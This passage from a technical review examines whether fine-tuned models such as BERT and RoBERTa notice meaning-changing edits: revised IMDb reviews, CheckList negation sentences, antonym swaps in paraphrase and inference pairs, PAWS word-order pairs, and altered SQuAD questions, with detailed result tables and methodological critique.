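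Besides swapping antonyms, some workers added sarcastic quotation marks or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, and one changed a world that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic". They also disagreed about where to edit. In reviews of up to 50 words, the places that both workers changed made up 42% of the places that either changed. In the longest reviews, the overlap was only 16%. A long review can evidently be reversed in many ways, which is another sign of its redundancy.

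BERT classified the revised reviews fairly accurately. After training on the 1,707 original reviews, it classified 87.4% of the original test reviews correctly and 82.2% of the revised ones. After training on 19,000 original reviews, it scored 93.2% and 88.3%. Kaushik and colleagues don't report consistency, but the second pair of accuracies implies that, of the original reviews BERT classified correctly, between 5% and 13% got the same prediction after revision.

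Older classifiers did far worse. The accuracy of a linear classifier that uses only a review's word counts fell from 80.0% on the originals to 51.0% on the revisions, about the level of guessing. It works much like the adding classifier described above, and a minimal edit leaves most of the words it adds up unchanged.

Gardner and colleagues rewrote the same 488 test reviews themselves for their IMDb contrast set. Three researchers spent about 70 hours on these and another 100 reviews, or roughly seven minutes per review. In one negative review they changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy" but left in a remark that the film had got a bad review in the paper. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. Its consistency, the share of reviews it classified correctly in both versions, was 77.8%, so it kept its prediction after the edit on about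 17% of the reviews it had first got right. Random mistakes at the rate it made on the originals would have affected only about 6% of those reviews.

The expert edits seem to have been harder for BERT than the crowd workers' edits, on which it had scored 88.3%. This comparison is fair only if Gardner and colleagues also trained their model on the 19,000 reviews, as its accuracy on the originals suggests. People labelled 94.3% of a sample of originals correctly and 93.9% of the edited versions. So although the sentiment may not have changed in Datta and colleagues' easy reviews, that explanation accounts for few of BERT's errors here.

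### What training on both versions changed

Kaushik and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on the revised reviews, alone and together with the originals.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,707 originals and their revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 93.2% | 88.3% |
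| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revisions | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The third and fourth rows make the fairest comparison because the amount of training data is the same. Replacing half of the original reviews with revisions raised accuracy on revised reviews by 9 points and lowered it on originals by 1.7 points. In the last row, accuracy on originals did not fall, and BERT did slightly better on revisions than on originals.

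Kaushik and colleagues explain the gain in terms of words that predict the label without expressing an opinion. Their linear classifier had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. The workers had no reason to edit such words, so each appears equally often under both labels once the training data includes both the original and edited reviews. The model then has to rely on the words the workers changed.

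Part of the improvement may come from BERT learning how the workers write, since the same pool of workers revised both the training and test reviews. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the revisions do have a recognisable style. But that style can't explain why the training also helped on text these workers hadn't edited. Compared with training on 3,400 originals, training on the mixed data raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

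Minimal edits may not be the best training material, though. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) consider them too simple and have a language model rewrite reviews more loosely to reverse their sentiment. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on human revisions.

### Sentences with a single opinion word

Redundancy matters much less in a sentence with one opinion and a word that reverses it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for writing many such sentences from templates. For example, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" yields "I didn't love the food". The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, which scored 92.7% and 94.8% on that dataset. The test sentences are mostly about air travel, while those in SST-2 are about films. The table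 gives the share of test sentences each model got wrong.

| Type of sentence | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion | "I despised that aircraft." | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negative expectation denied at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negated positive word after an interruption | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0% | 30.2% |
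| Question answered with "no" | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Opinion that has changed | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 18.8% | 11.0% |

CheckList scores these sentences one at a time, but the first row lets us read the others as evidence of undersensitivity. It shows that both models almost always classify a plain opinion word correctly. If BERT labels "The food is not poor" negative, it has therefore most likely given the same label it would give without "not". The models respond when "awful" replaces "great", but they often miss a reversal that leaves the opinion word in place and depends on a small word elsewhere in the sentence.

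Another negation test had failure rates of 98.4% and 95.4%, but it reveals almost nothing about negation. To pass, a model must give a neutral prediction for sentences such as "This aircraft is not private". Ribeiro and colleagues count a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" is between one third and two thirds. SST-2 has no neutral label, and the models also failed on 94.6% and 81.8% of neutral sentences without negation.

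In CheckList's expected-direction tests, Ribeiro and colleagues added a phrase such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines, and counted a failure only if the sentiment score became more positive by over 0.1. BERT never failed this test, and it failed the reverse test, which added phrases such as "You are extraordinary.", on 0.2% of tweets. These results don't show that BERT took the added phrases into account, because a model that ignored them would also have passed. RoBERTa failed the two tests on 13.2% and 10.2% of tweets, but in those cases its score moved in the wrong direction, which is a different fault from not moving.

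BERT scored 92.7% on SST-2 even though it did badly on some negations. Sentences with a negation make up 18% of the SST-2 validation set, and BERT classified 91.5% of them correctly. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) offer a likely explanation in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*. In the eight datasets they examined, negations were rarer than in ordinary English and often unimportant, so a model could ignore many of them and still predict the right label. Models did substantially worse when the negation mattered.

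La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, obtained a milder result with short sentences about films. Their BERT scored 90% on SST-2, 86% on an existing collection of negated sentences, and 79% on template sentences with one simple negation, such as "This thriller movie is not very boring". Some of its errors are debatable, because the templates count "not very boring" as positive while CheckList would also accept neutral. Four small networks without BERT's pretraining also scored about 90% on SST-2 but got only 40% to 48% of the template sentences right, over 30 points below BERT.

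### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The figures so far are for models and tests from 2019 to 2022. Wang and Song found in 2026 that current language models do better on rewritten reviews. There is less recent work on fine-tuned encoders, and it often uses them to study something else.

In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models rewrite IMDb reviews to reverse the prediction of a fine-tuned BERT. With a plain request for a minimal edit, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) changed BERT's prediction on 92.4% of reviews, and the much smaller OLMo 2 did so on 58.5%. BERT was the same in both cases, so its apparent failure rate was 8% or 42% depending on which model did the editing. Presumably many of OLMo's edits didn't reverse the review's sentiment. When the editing models received feedback and could try again, BERT changed its prediction on at least 96% of reviews, but the editing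 stopped as soon as the prediction changed. This result shows that BERT's prediction can nearly always be reversed, but not that it changes whenever the correct label does.

The same paper repeats Kaushik and colleagues' training experiment. A classifier trained only on original reviews scored 77.9% on ordinary test reviews and 50.1% on human-revised ones. Adding human-revised reviews to its training data raised these scores to 92.7% and 91.3%. Before that addition, the classifier was much weaker than Kaushik and colleagues' BERT, and its drop to chance on revised reviews looks more like that of their linear classifier.

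Negation remains a problem in newer tests. *FLUKE* (2025) applies a range of linguistic changes to SST-2 sentences and reports that negation significantly affected every model tested, including both smaller pretrained models and large language models. Adding a second opinion word to a sentence also misled them easily. The smaller models were less robust overall than the large ones, except Claude 3.5. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) recommend testing sentiment classifiers with four changes, including negation, before deployment.

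### How much does redundancy explain?

A model can reasonably keep its prediction when the words left in a review still support the old label. This redundancy can also cause a real mistake, when the review's overall sentiment has changed but the model gives the leftover words more weight than the new ones. Redundancy justifies the unchanged predictions in Datta and colleagues' examples and probably those for many of OLMo's edits. It justifies few of the errors on Gardner and colleagues' reviews, since people labelled those edits almost as accurately as the originals.

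Opinion words left over from the original text are a plausible cause of many of those errors. An edit that changes only a few words leaves old opinions next to new ones, and BERT is poor at deciding between conflicting opinions even in short sentences. On sentences of mixed sentiment, such as "A very bad plot for a very good movie", La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's BERT was right only 60% to 70% of the time. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, for instance by checking whether BERT fails more often when an editor leaves more of the old opinion words in place.

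Aspect-based sentiment analysis offers a rough check on whether the opinions left unedited in a review mislead the model. The classifier labels the opinion of one thing, such as the food in a restaurant review, so an editor can reverse that opinion and leave the praise for everything else unchanged. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a classifier trained on ordinary data had an accuracy of 87.2% on the standard test but only 62.8% on pairs with edited opinions. That gap of 24 points is more than twice the one Gardner and colleagues found for whole reviews. We would expect a larger gap if unedited opinions mislead the model, although the two studies used different data and editing methods. Adding edits that had passed automatic checks to the training data raised accuracy on the edited pairs to 74.6%.

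But leftover opinions can't explain the CheckList failures. "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" contains only one opinion word, which the sentence denies. BERT got 84.8% of such sentences wrong, while RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same data, got 7.2% wrong, so the errors must come from how the model combines the words.

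## Do paraphrase and inference models notice when a word is swapped for its opposite?

Reversing a few words in a film review may not change its overall sentiment, but reversing even one word often changes the relation between two texts. Two questions are duplicates only if they ask for the same thing in every respect that matters, and a hypothesis follows from a premise only if all of it follows. For example, "How can I gain weight quickly?" and "What is a fast way to gain weight?" are duplicates, but changing "gain" to "lose" in one of them makes them different questions, regardless of how many other words match.

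A classifier that measured only word overlap would handle such an edit badly. If two ten-word questions are identical, replacing one word in one of them lowers the share of matching words from 100% to 90%. To reject the edited pair, the classifier would need a threshold above 90%, which would also make it reject most real paraphrases.

Swapping a word for its opposite has a less predictable effect in inference pairs, because a premise usually contains details that the hypothesis doesn't mention. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, discuss an SNLI premise in which a little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest. The hypothesis is that a pair of siblings are on a bridge. The hypothesis still follows if "little" is changed to "big" in the premise, whereas changing a word in the hypothesis is more likely to affect whether it follows.

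### Searching for an antonym that the model misses

Chen and colleagues took models fine-tuned in the ordinary way and searched for failures among the pairs each model had labelled correctly. The search first ranks the words by how much they influence the prediction. Starting with the most influential, it looks up a word's antonyms in WordNet, discards those that are a different part of speech, and substitutes one of the rest. If the prediction stays the same, the pair counts as a failure. Otherwise, the search can try another antonym or another word. It changes only one word at a time, since a second antonym could cancel out the first.

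In one failure, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI was given the premise that employers are still driving and the hypothesis that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. It predicted entailment with a probability of 99.3%. The search then changed "employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis. The premise does not mention employees, but BERT still predicted entailment, now with a probability of 99.5%.

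Chen and colleagues left out non-duplicate questions and neutral inference pairs, whose labels rarely change when a word is swapped for its antonym. They kept contradictions, but some of these also keep their label after a swap. For example, "A soccer game occurring at sunset" contradicts "A basketball game is occurring at sunrise" in both the sport and the time of day. Changing "sunrise" to "sunset" removes only the difference in time, so the pair is still a contradiction.

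The table gives the results for normally trained models. The last column comes from a separate search that replaced words with synonyms and counted a failure if the prediction changed.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Prediction unchanged after an antonym | Prediction changed by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | QQP | 90.8% | 44.9% | 21.2% |
| BERT | MRPC | 85.4% | 67.8% | 8.2% |
| BERT | MNLI | 84.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
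| BERT | SNLI | 90.8% | 69.9% | 27.5% |
| RoBERTa | QQP | 91.2% | 40.5% | 18.9% |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | 87.7% | 55.9% | 30.9% |

Accuracy does not reliably predict the antonym rate. BERT has the same accuracy on QQP and SNLI, but the search found a missed antonym for 45% of the eligible pairs in QQP and 70% in SNLI. On MNLI, RoBERTa is 3.7 points more accurate than BERT, but its antonym rate is only 1.6 points lower. These MNLI figures are for texts from the same sources as the training data. On texts from other sources, the antonym rates were slightly higher, at 58.6% for BERT and 57.7% for RoBERTa.

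The last two columns are not directly comparable, because the synonym search could change any number of words. MRPC still stands out, with the lowest synonym rate and nearly the highest antonym rate. A model that strongly tends to answer "equivalent" would produce this pattern, and 68% of MRPC's pairs are equivalent. MRPC's news sentences are also longer than most Quora questions, so the antonym search probably had more antonyms to try.

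### How far can we trust these rates?

Nobody checked the labels of the edited pairs, and the search tends to select edits that leave the correct label unchanged. For example, it would select a change from "little girl" to "big girl" if the model sensibly ignored it.

We can roughly estimate the effect from LIT, the rule-based editing method, where experts disputed 24% of the labels for label-changing edits. If the same share of the antonym edits left the correct label unchanged, and BERT rightly kept its prediction on 95% of those, it would have kept its prediction on (0.449 − 0.24 × 0.95) / 0.76, or about 29%, of the remaining QQP pairs. The same calculation gives about 46% for MNLI.

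Even these lower figures count a pair as a miss if BERT missed any one of several edits. If each Quora pair had five usable antonyms and BERT missed each one independently, a miss rate of 7% per antonym would be enough to produce the 29% figure. That is below BERT's ordinary error rate on QQP, which is about 9%. The misses are probably not independent, so the true average should be higher than 7%. To find out how often BERT misses a typical antonym, we need tests that make one edit per pair, preferably with labels that people have checked.

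*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit that applies 80 types of edit across 12 language tasks. One edit type, SwapAnt, replaces words with antonyms without using the model under test, so the edits aren't chosen to target a particular model's weaknesses. Gui and colleagues ran it on MNLI pairs from sources outside the training data, testing two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, another pretrained transformer. Average accuracy fell from 88.6% on the original pairs to 65.3% on the edited ones, where individual models scored between 50% and 76%.

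The smaller BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 55.7%, so it got 44.3% of the edited pairs wrong. Even if it had repeated its original, correct answer in all those cases, its unchanged-prediction rate would be 44.3 / 85.1, or 52%, compared with the 58.6% found by the search on the same part of MNLI. The true SwapAnt rate is probably lower than 52%, since some of BERT's wrong answers may have been switches from entailment to neutral.

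The test seems to have had only 255 pairs, since all 16 accuracies, before and after the edit, are whole multiples of 1/255. With so few pairs, a difference of three or four points between two models could easily be chance, but an average drop of 23 points could not. Three native speakers rated how natural and grammatical samples of TextFlint's edited texts were, but they weren't asked whether the new labels were correct, so this test has the same weakness as the antonym search.

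### Earlier tests with checked labels

The clearest antonym test with human labels is slightly older than BERT. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from the SNLI training set and replaced one word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis. A synonym or a more general word should give an entailment. An antonym, or another member of the same category, should give a contradiction, as when a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar. The saxophone example is a contradiction only because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event; otherwise, they could be about different men.

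Three workers judged whether the sentences in each pair described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was ungrammatical. The researchers dropped a pair if any worker called the hypothesis ungrammatical and otherwise took the label from the majority's answers. This left 8,193 pairs, 87% of them contradictions. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI itself.

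The neural networks of the time often failed to detect that a word had been swapped for its opposite. Three that had scored 85% to 88% on SNLI scored 52% to 66% on the new pairs. They classified 86% to 99.7% of the synonym pairs correctly, but only 42% to 70% of the main set of antonym pairs. When the premise and hypothesis were nearly identical, these models tended to predict entailment, which is correct for synonyms but not for antonyms.

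Glockner and colleagues found that a network with fixed word vectors failed more often when the vectors of two contradictory words were more alike. Its accuracy fell from 46% for the least similar group of word pairs to 20% for the most similar. Another network, which adjusted its word vectors during training, did better on word pairs it had often seen in contradictions. Its accuracy was 40% on pairs that had never appeared that way in training and 98.5% on pairs that had appeared that way at least 100 times.

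A simple rule that looked up the two words in WordNet scored 85.8%, better than all three networks. On a set of antonyms taken from WordNet, it matched the human labels 94.5% of the time. This suggests that the antonym search's assumption, that an antonym changes the label, can be right about 95% of the time. If the rule failed on only 5% of the Quora edits, correcting for those failures would lower BERT's rate only from 45% to 42%. But the sentences in these pairs were identical apart from the replaced word, and the researchers had filtered out odd replacements. The rule must fail more often on ordinary pairs, where a premise can contain words that have no bearing on the hypothesis.

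Sanchez Carmona and colleagues tested a subtler change in the same year. They swapped two related words between the premise and the hypothesis, without adding a new word. For example, if two siblings are on a footbridge, they are also on a bridge, so the original label is entailment. After the swap, the premise is that they are on a bridge and the hypothesis is that they are on a footbridge. The hypothesis may or may not be true, so the label becomes neutral. The researchers labelled the swapped pairs by hand.

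Three networks labelled 82% to 90% of the original pairs correctly, but only 27% to 51% of the swapped pairs whose label had changed. The originals came from the training set, so they were probably easier than new pairs. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues called the fault "insensitivity", the tendency to give an altered pair its old label because the two versions look alike.

Their other swaps involved antonyms. Swapping "sunset" and "sunrise" between two sentences, for example, leaves them just as contradictory as before, so a model should keep its prediction even though each sentence now contains the opposite word.

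Exchanging the subject and object of a sentence produced even lower scores. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* takes SNLI pairs with true hypotheses, such as "A woman is using a large umbrella", and turns the hypotheses into sentences like "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Without extra training, three models got 1% to 5% of these reversals right, but 81% to 84% of ordinary passive sentences. One of the three, an early pretrained GPT-type transformer, scored 5.4% on the reversals. A program made and labeled the reversals, but few readers would dispute that the umbrella sentence is false.

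### The same words in a different order

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) ran a similar test on BERT itself, with labels that people had checked. Their dataset contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share all or nearly all of their words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but different meanings.

To make such pairs, a program labels each word in a sentence by its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. It then rearranges the words so that each position keeps the same type of word. For example, "New York" can change places with "Florida", but not with "from". A language model scores the candidate sentences, and the program keeps the best one only if it is nearly as natural as the original. About 3% of the candidates met this condition.

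People then corrected or rejected the new sentences without seeing the originals, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Individual raters agreed with the majority 92.0% of the time on the Quora pairs and 94.7% on the Wikipedia pairs. Zhang and colleagues used only pairs that at least four raters agreed on. One excluded pair consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five raters thought these were different questions, although a difference between two things is the same in either direction.

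Swapping words mostly produces pairs that are not paraphrases. To balance these in the Wikipedia part, the researchers added pairs made by translating sentences into German and back, which usually keeps the meaning but changes the order of some words. High word overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two sentences are paraphrases.

BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora question pairs but 33.5% on the 677 Quora pairs in the PAWS test. It labelled "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as duplicates. About 31% of the PAWS Quora pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "duplicate" would have scored about 31%. If BERT recognised all the paraphrases, it rejected only about 3% of the non-paraphrases; if it recognised 90%, it rejected about 8%.

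This can be seen as undersensitivity because BERT presumably labels two identical questions as duplicates, and it nearly always gives the same label after two words in one of them are swapped. Neither of the main objections to the antonym search applies here, since five people judged each pair and nobody chose the edits by testing them on BERT.

But PAWS tests for word order, and a model could fail it while still detecting a word that appears in only one of the two questions. Every word in "Can a good person become bad?" also appears in the other question. In the antonym test, "sameness" appears in only one question, so the model could use it to tell the two apart. This may be why BERT fails on nearly all the PAWS non-paraphrases, whereas trying several antonyms made it fail on fewer than half of the duplicate questions.

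Zhang and colleagues then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data. BERT's score on the PAWS Quora pairs rose to 85.0%, and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. A simpler model that compares only the words and two-word phrases in each sentence improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT could therefore use word order but hadn't learned to do so from QQP. Only about 1,000 of QQP's 400,000 pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are duplicates.

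The extra training doesn't necessarily carry over to other kinds of text. The researchers tested this with a smaller network called DIIN. On the Wikipedia pairs, where a perfect score is 100, DIIN scored 46.0 after training on QQP alone and 70.5 after training that included the PAWS Quora pairs. It scored 92.9 when its training data included Wikipedia pairs instead of the Quora pairs.

A model can also score well on PAWS and still make errors on easier material. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) describes a comparison of large language models with models trained specifically to detect paraphrases. The trained models did well on PAWS-X, a later test of the same type, but labelled many sentences with different meanings as paraphrases in other kinds of text. The large language models scored worse on PAWS-X but gave more reasonable answers on the other texts. In response, the paper introduces a benchmark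 of sentence pairs that vary in both wording and meaning, so that a model can't do well by mastering one type of difficult pair.

### Antonyms combined with negation

A sentence can keep its meaning when a word is replaced with its antonym and "not" is added, so a test can use both changes to separate meaning from wording. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) built the SemAntoNeg test on this idea in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*. Each of its 3,152 items has a sentence and three possible paraphrases. For "I'm guilty", the options are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". Only the last has the same meaning, but its wording is the least similar to the original because it makes both changes, while the others make one each.

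The test covers 114 sentence-embedding models, many of them based on BERT or RoBERTa. Such a model turns each sentence into a single vector, and the closer two vectors are in direction, the more similar the sentences should be. An item counted as correct if the true paraphrase's vector was closest to the original's. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The table gives the results for four groups of models.

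| Fine-tuned for | Models | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks at once | 8 | 1.9% | 14.1% | 35.4% |
| Detecting paraphrases | 15 | 0.03% | 58.7% | 79.9% |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 9 | 58.7% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| Natural language inference | 15 | 66.6% | 83.7% | 93.6% |

A score near zero is far worse than guessing, so those models must have been following a rule that is nearly always wrong here. Vahtola and colleagues found that when the weakest paraphrase models made errors, they usually chose the option that only adds or removes "not". For "I'm guilty", they would choose "I'm not guilty", which shares the most words with the original but means the opposite.

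These results don't apply directly to the classifiers in the antonym search, because an embedding can lose a distinction that a classifier built on the same network would keep. A sentence-embedding model compresses each sentence into one vector before comparing the two, while a BERT classifier reads both sentences together and can compare "guilty" with "innocent" directly.

The inference models' success seems to conflict with the search by Chen and colleagues, in which BERT missed antonyms more often on MNLI and SNLI than on QQP. But the two tests use different criteria. SemAntoNeg requires only that the right sentence comes out closer than two wrong ones, while the search counts a failure if any of several antonyms leaves the label unchanged. The search's inference edits also include changes to details of the premise that may not affect the correct label.

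Vahtola and colleagues suggest that inference training helps because its examples contain more negation, while models trained on paraphrase datasets mostly learn synonyms. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it by varying the training data. The advantage is limited to this kind of sentence. BERT-large trained for inference scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but only 75.9% on MRPC, where the best models trained for paraphrase detection exceed 90%.

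SemAntoNeg covers only one pattern, "not" with an adjective, and the word "good" appears in over 270 of its original sentences. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) covers negation more broadly. It gives BERT and RoBERTa further pretraining, fine-tunes them, and tests them on inference pairs with added negations, including pairs based on SNLI and MNLI, and on questions about passages in which the negation can be a phrase such as "with the exception of".

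The errors of the best models on SemAntoNeg suggest that any test that takes its antonyms from WordNet may include pairs that are not really opposites. Twelve models scored above 83%, and they had 105 errors in common. In 70 of these, the supposed antonyms were "possible" and "actual", and in another 17 they were "same" and "other", so these two doubtful pairs accounted for over 80% of the shared errors. Both pairs had survived a manual check in which Vahtola and colleagues removed other WordNet pairs, such as "hungry" and "thirsty". The antonym search also used WordNet, but without a manual check.

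## Do question-answering models notice when the question or the passage changes?

In a task with two labels, a model that gets the original right and the edited version wrong gives the same label twice. An extractive question-answering model chooses among hundreds of spans, so it is unlikely to repeat an answer by accident. If it gives the same answer to two different questions, it has probably relied on something they have in common. It is harder to decide what the model should do instead, because an edited question usually has no answer in the passage.

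### Searching for questions that get the same answer

The main evidence on BERT comes from Welbl and colleagues. They ran tagging software over the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0's training set and collected an average of 5,126 names of each type, such as people or places, and 2,337 words of each grammatical class. Their search alters a question by replacing a name with another of the same type, or a word with another of the same class. It accepts the altered question x′ only if the model still gives its original answer ŷ, and with a higher probability than before:

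P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x).

The size of the search depends on two parameters. The width, η, is the number of replacements the search tries on each question at each step, and the depth, ρ, is the maximum number of steps. With a depth of two, "Who was the duke in the battle of Hastings?" can become "Who was the duke in the expedition of Roger?"

In the Fort Caroline example, the passage says that the Spanish attacked the fort and renamed it San Mateo. Possible edits to the question "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" include changing "Fort Caroline" to "Fort Knox" and "Spanish" to "Hungarian". The successful edit changes "Fort Caroline" to "Robert Oppenheimer", presumably because the software had misclassified the fort as a person. BERT-large's confidence in "San Mateo" then rises from 98% to 99%, so the search stops and records a failure by the model.

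The search counts only cases where BERT's confidence rises, which makes the count conservative in one way. If its confidence had fallen to 97%, BERT would still have given an answer that the passage doesn't support, but the search would not have counted the case.

Welbl and colleagues trained BERT-large on 95% of SQuAD 2.0's training data and ran the search on the separate development set, where the model's F1 score was 76.5%. Part-of-speech swaps succeeded on 60% to 95% of questions, depending on the size of the search, and name swaps succeeded on fewer. The table gives the failure rates for name swaps at four search widths. The second row uses a list of names that shares none with the first. The third row is for a BERT-base model fine-tuned on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles that, like SQuAD 2.0, includes unanswerable ones.

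| Model and names | η = 32 | η = 64 | η = 128 | η = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0 | 44.0% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| BERT-large, SQuAD 2.0, second list of names | 40.7% | 45.2% | 48.6% | 51.7% |
| BERT-base, NewsQA | 34.2% | 34.7% | 36.4% | 37.3% |

The 54.7% comes from a search of depth 6. A single step of width 32 already succeeded on 34% of the questions. Doubling the width from 128 to 256 added only two percentage points, so the failures seem to be concentrated in certain questions.

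### How many of the failures are real?

Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful edits of each kind, all from searches of width 256 and depth 6. They called an edit valid if the new question required a different answer or had no answer in the passage.

| Verdict | Name swaps | Part-of-speech swaps | Example of an edited question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 84% | 51% | "When did Tuvalu withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?" |
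| Makes no sense | 5% | 24% | "Who built the monks?" |
| Same correct answer | 5% | 15% | "Who leads the commissioning Government?" |
| Ungrammatical | 6% | 10% | "What would platform lower if there were fewer people?" |

Adjusting for these shares removes most of the apparent difference between the two kinds of swap. If 84% of the name-swap failures are valid, the rate falls from 54.7% to about 46%. If 51% of the part-of-speech failures are valid, and the search was about the same size, the rate falls from 95% to about 48%. Both adjusted figures are probably too low, because the search stops at its first success. When that edit is invalid, the search may miss a valid one that would also have succeeded.

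Some of the valid edits still produce strange questions. One original question asked what city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of Australia. When "Australia" was replaced with "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited", BERT's confidence in "Melbourne" rose from 63% to 75%. This output is wrong, because SQuAD 2.0's rules require "no answer", but it isn't absurd, because a helpful person might also reply "Melbourne", assuming that the questioner had made a mistake. The question about Tuvalu is better evidence because it asks something sensible about a different country.

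The failure rate also includes questions that had no answer to begin with. Welbl and colleagues left out questions for which BERT had originally predicted "no answer", but kept those it had answered wrongly. About half of the development set is unanswerable, and BERT gave an answer to 24% of that half, so these questions must make up at least about 19% of those the rate covers. They are normally still unanswerable after a name swap, so if BERT gives the same answer again, it is repeating a mistake rather than missing a change. The audit would still count such an edit as valid. Without separate rates for answerable and unanswerable questions, we can't tell whether including the unanswerable ones raises or lowers the overall rate.

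### Which questions were vulnerable?

BERT's average confidence in its original answer was 72.9% for the questions on which the name search succeeded and 83.8% for the others. After the successful edits, the average for the vulnerable questions rose to 78.2%. The test itself explains part of the difference between the two groups, since a probability that starts near 100% has little room to rise. But the search could still succeed when confidence was high. When it changed Fresno to Kilbride in a question about an ethnic neighbourhood, BERT's confidence in "Chinatown" rose from 99.8% to 99.9%.

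BERT was also less accurate on the vulnerable questions, giving exactly the right answer to 56.4% of them, compared with 73.0% for the whole development set. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the whole set includes unanswerable questions that BERT correctly declined to answer, and the search did not include those.

Vulnerable questions were slightly longer, averaging 12.3 word pieces against 11.1 for the rest. A longer question may contain more names to replace. Questions beginning with "what" made up 42.1% of the vulnerable group and 56.4% of the rest. "What" narrows the type of answer less than a word like "where", which calls for a place, so the model may have to use more of the question. A later experiment on passages with only one candidate answer tests this explanation more directly.

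Vulnerable questions mostly contained the same types of names as other questions, except that countries, cities and other political places caused more failures. Welbl and colleagues suggest that models represent such places with similar vectors, which makes them harder to tell apart.

The overlap between the original and altered questions seems to matter a great deal. Welbl and colleagues also tried replacing a question with unrelated ones from the SQuAD 2.0 training set, and this rarely worked. In one of a few extreme cases, BERT answered "Catholic orthodoxy" with 78% confidence when asked for the religion of the Normans, and with 84% confidence when asked about a type of proof system in computer science.

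### What if the model cannot decline to answer?

SQuAD 1.1 models did much worse on the same test. A single step of width 32 with name swaps succeeded on 70% of questions, compared with 34% for SQuAD 2.0 models. But a SQuAD 1.1 model cannot predict "no answer", so repeating "San Mateo" for the question about Oppenheimer isn't clearly a mistake.

The probabilities don't help either. Each word's probability of starting the answer is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these terms over the whole passage. Suppose that replacing the fort with Oppenheimer lowers every word's score by the same amount, c. The factor e^(−c) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so the probabilities are unchanged even though every score has fallen. A SQuAD 2.0 model also scores the opening marker. If that score stays the same while the others fall, the probability of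 "no answer" goes up.

Welbl and colleagues take the difference between 70% and 34% as a sign that SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions made the model more sensitive. That is plausible, but the comparison combines two changes. The SQuAD 2.0 model was trained on thousands of questions with a misleading detail, and it also has an output for rejecting them.

### Negating the question

A model that can output "no answer" may not do so for the right reason. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on five datasets, all with an option to mark a question unanswerable. They negated every test question, for example by changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader". The original answer is plainly wrong for the negated question, so the test can detect when a model still gives it, even if the right response is unclear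 because the passage names several people who weren't the leader.

In a separate test, they added "really", "definitely" or "actually" to each question, which should not change the answer. Every F1 score in the table is measured against the original answer, so a low score is good only in the last column.

| Fine-tuned on | Source of questions | Original | Filler word added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
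| SQuAD 2.0 | workers reading a Wikipedia passage | 75.6 | 69.5 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | trivia websites | 58.7 | 56.5 | 42.0 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 73.5 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
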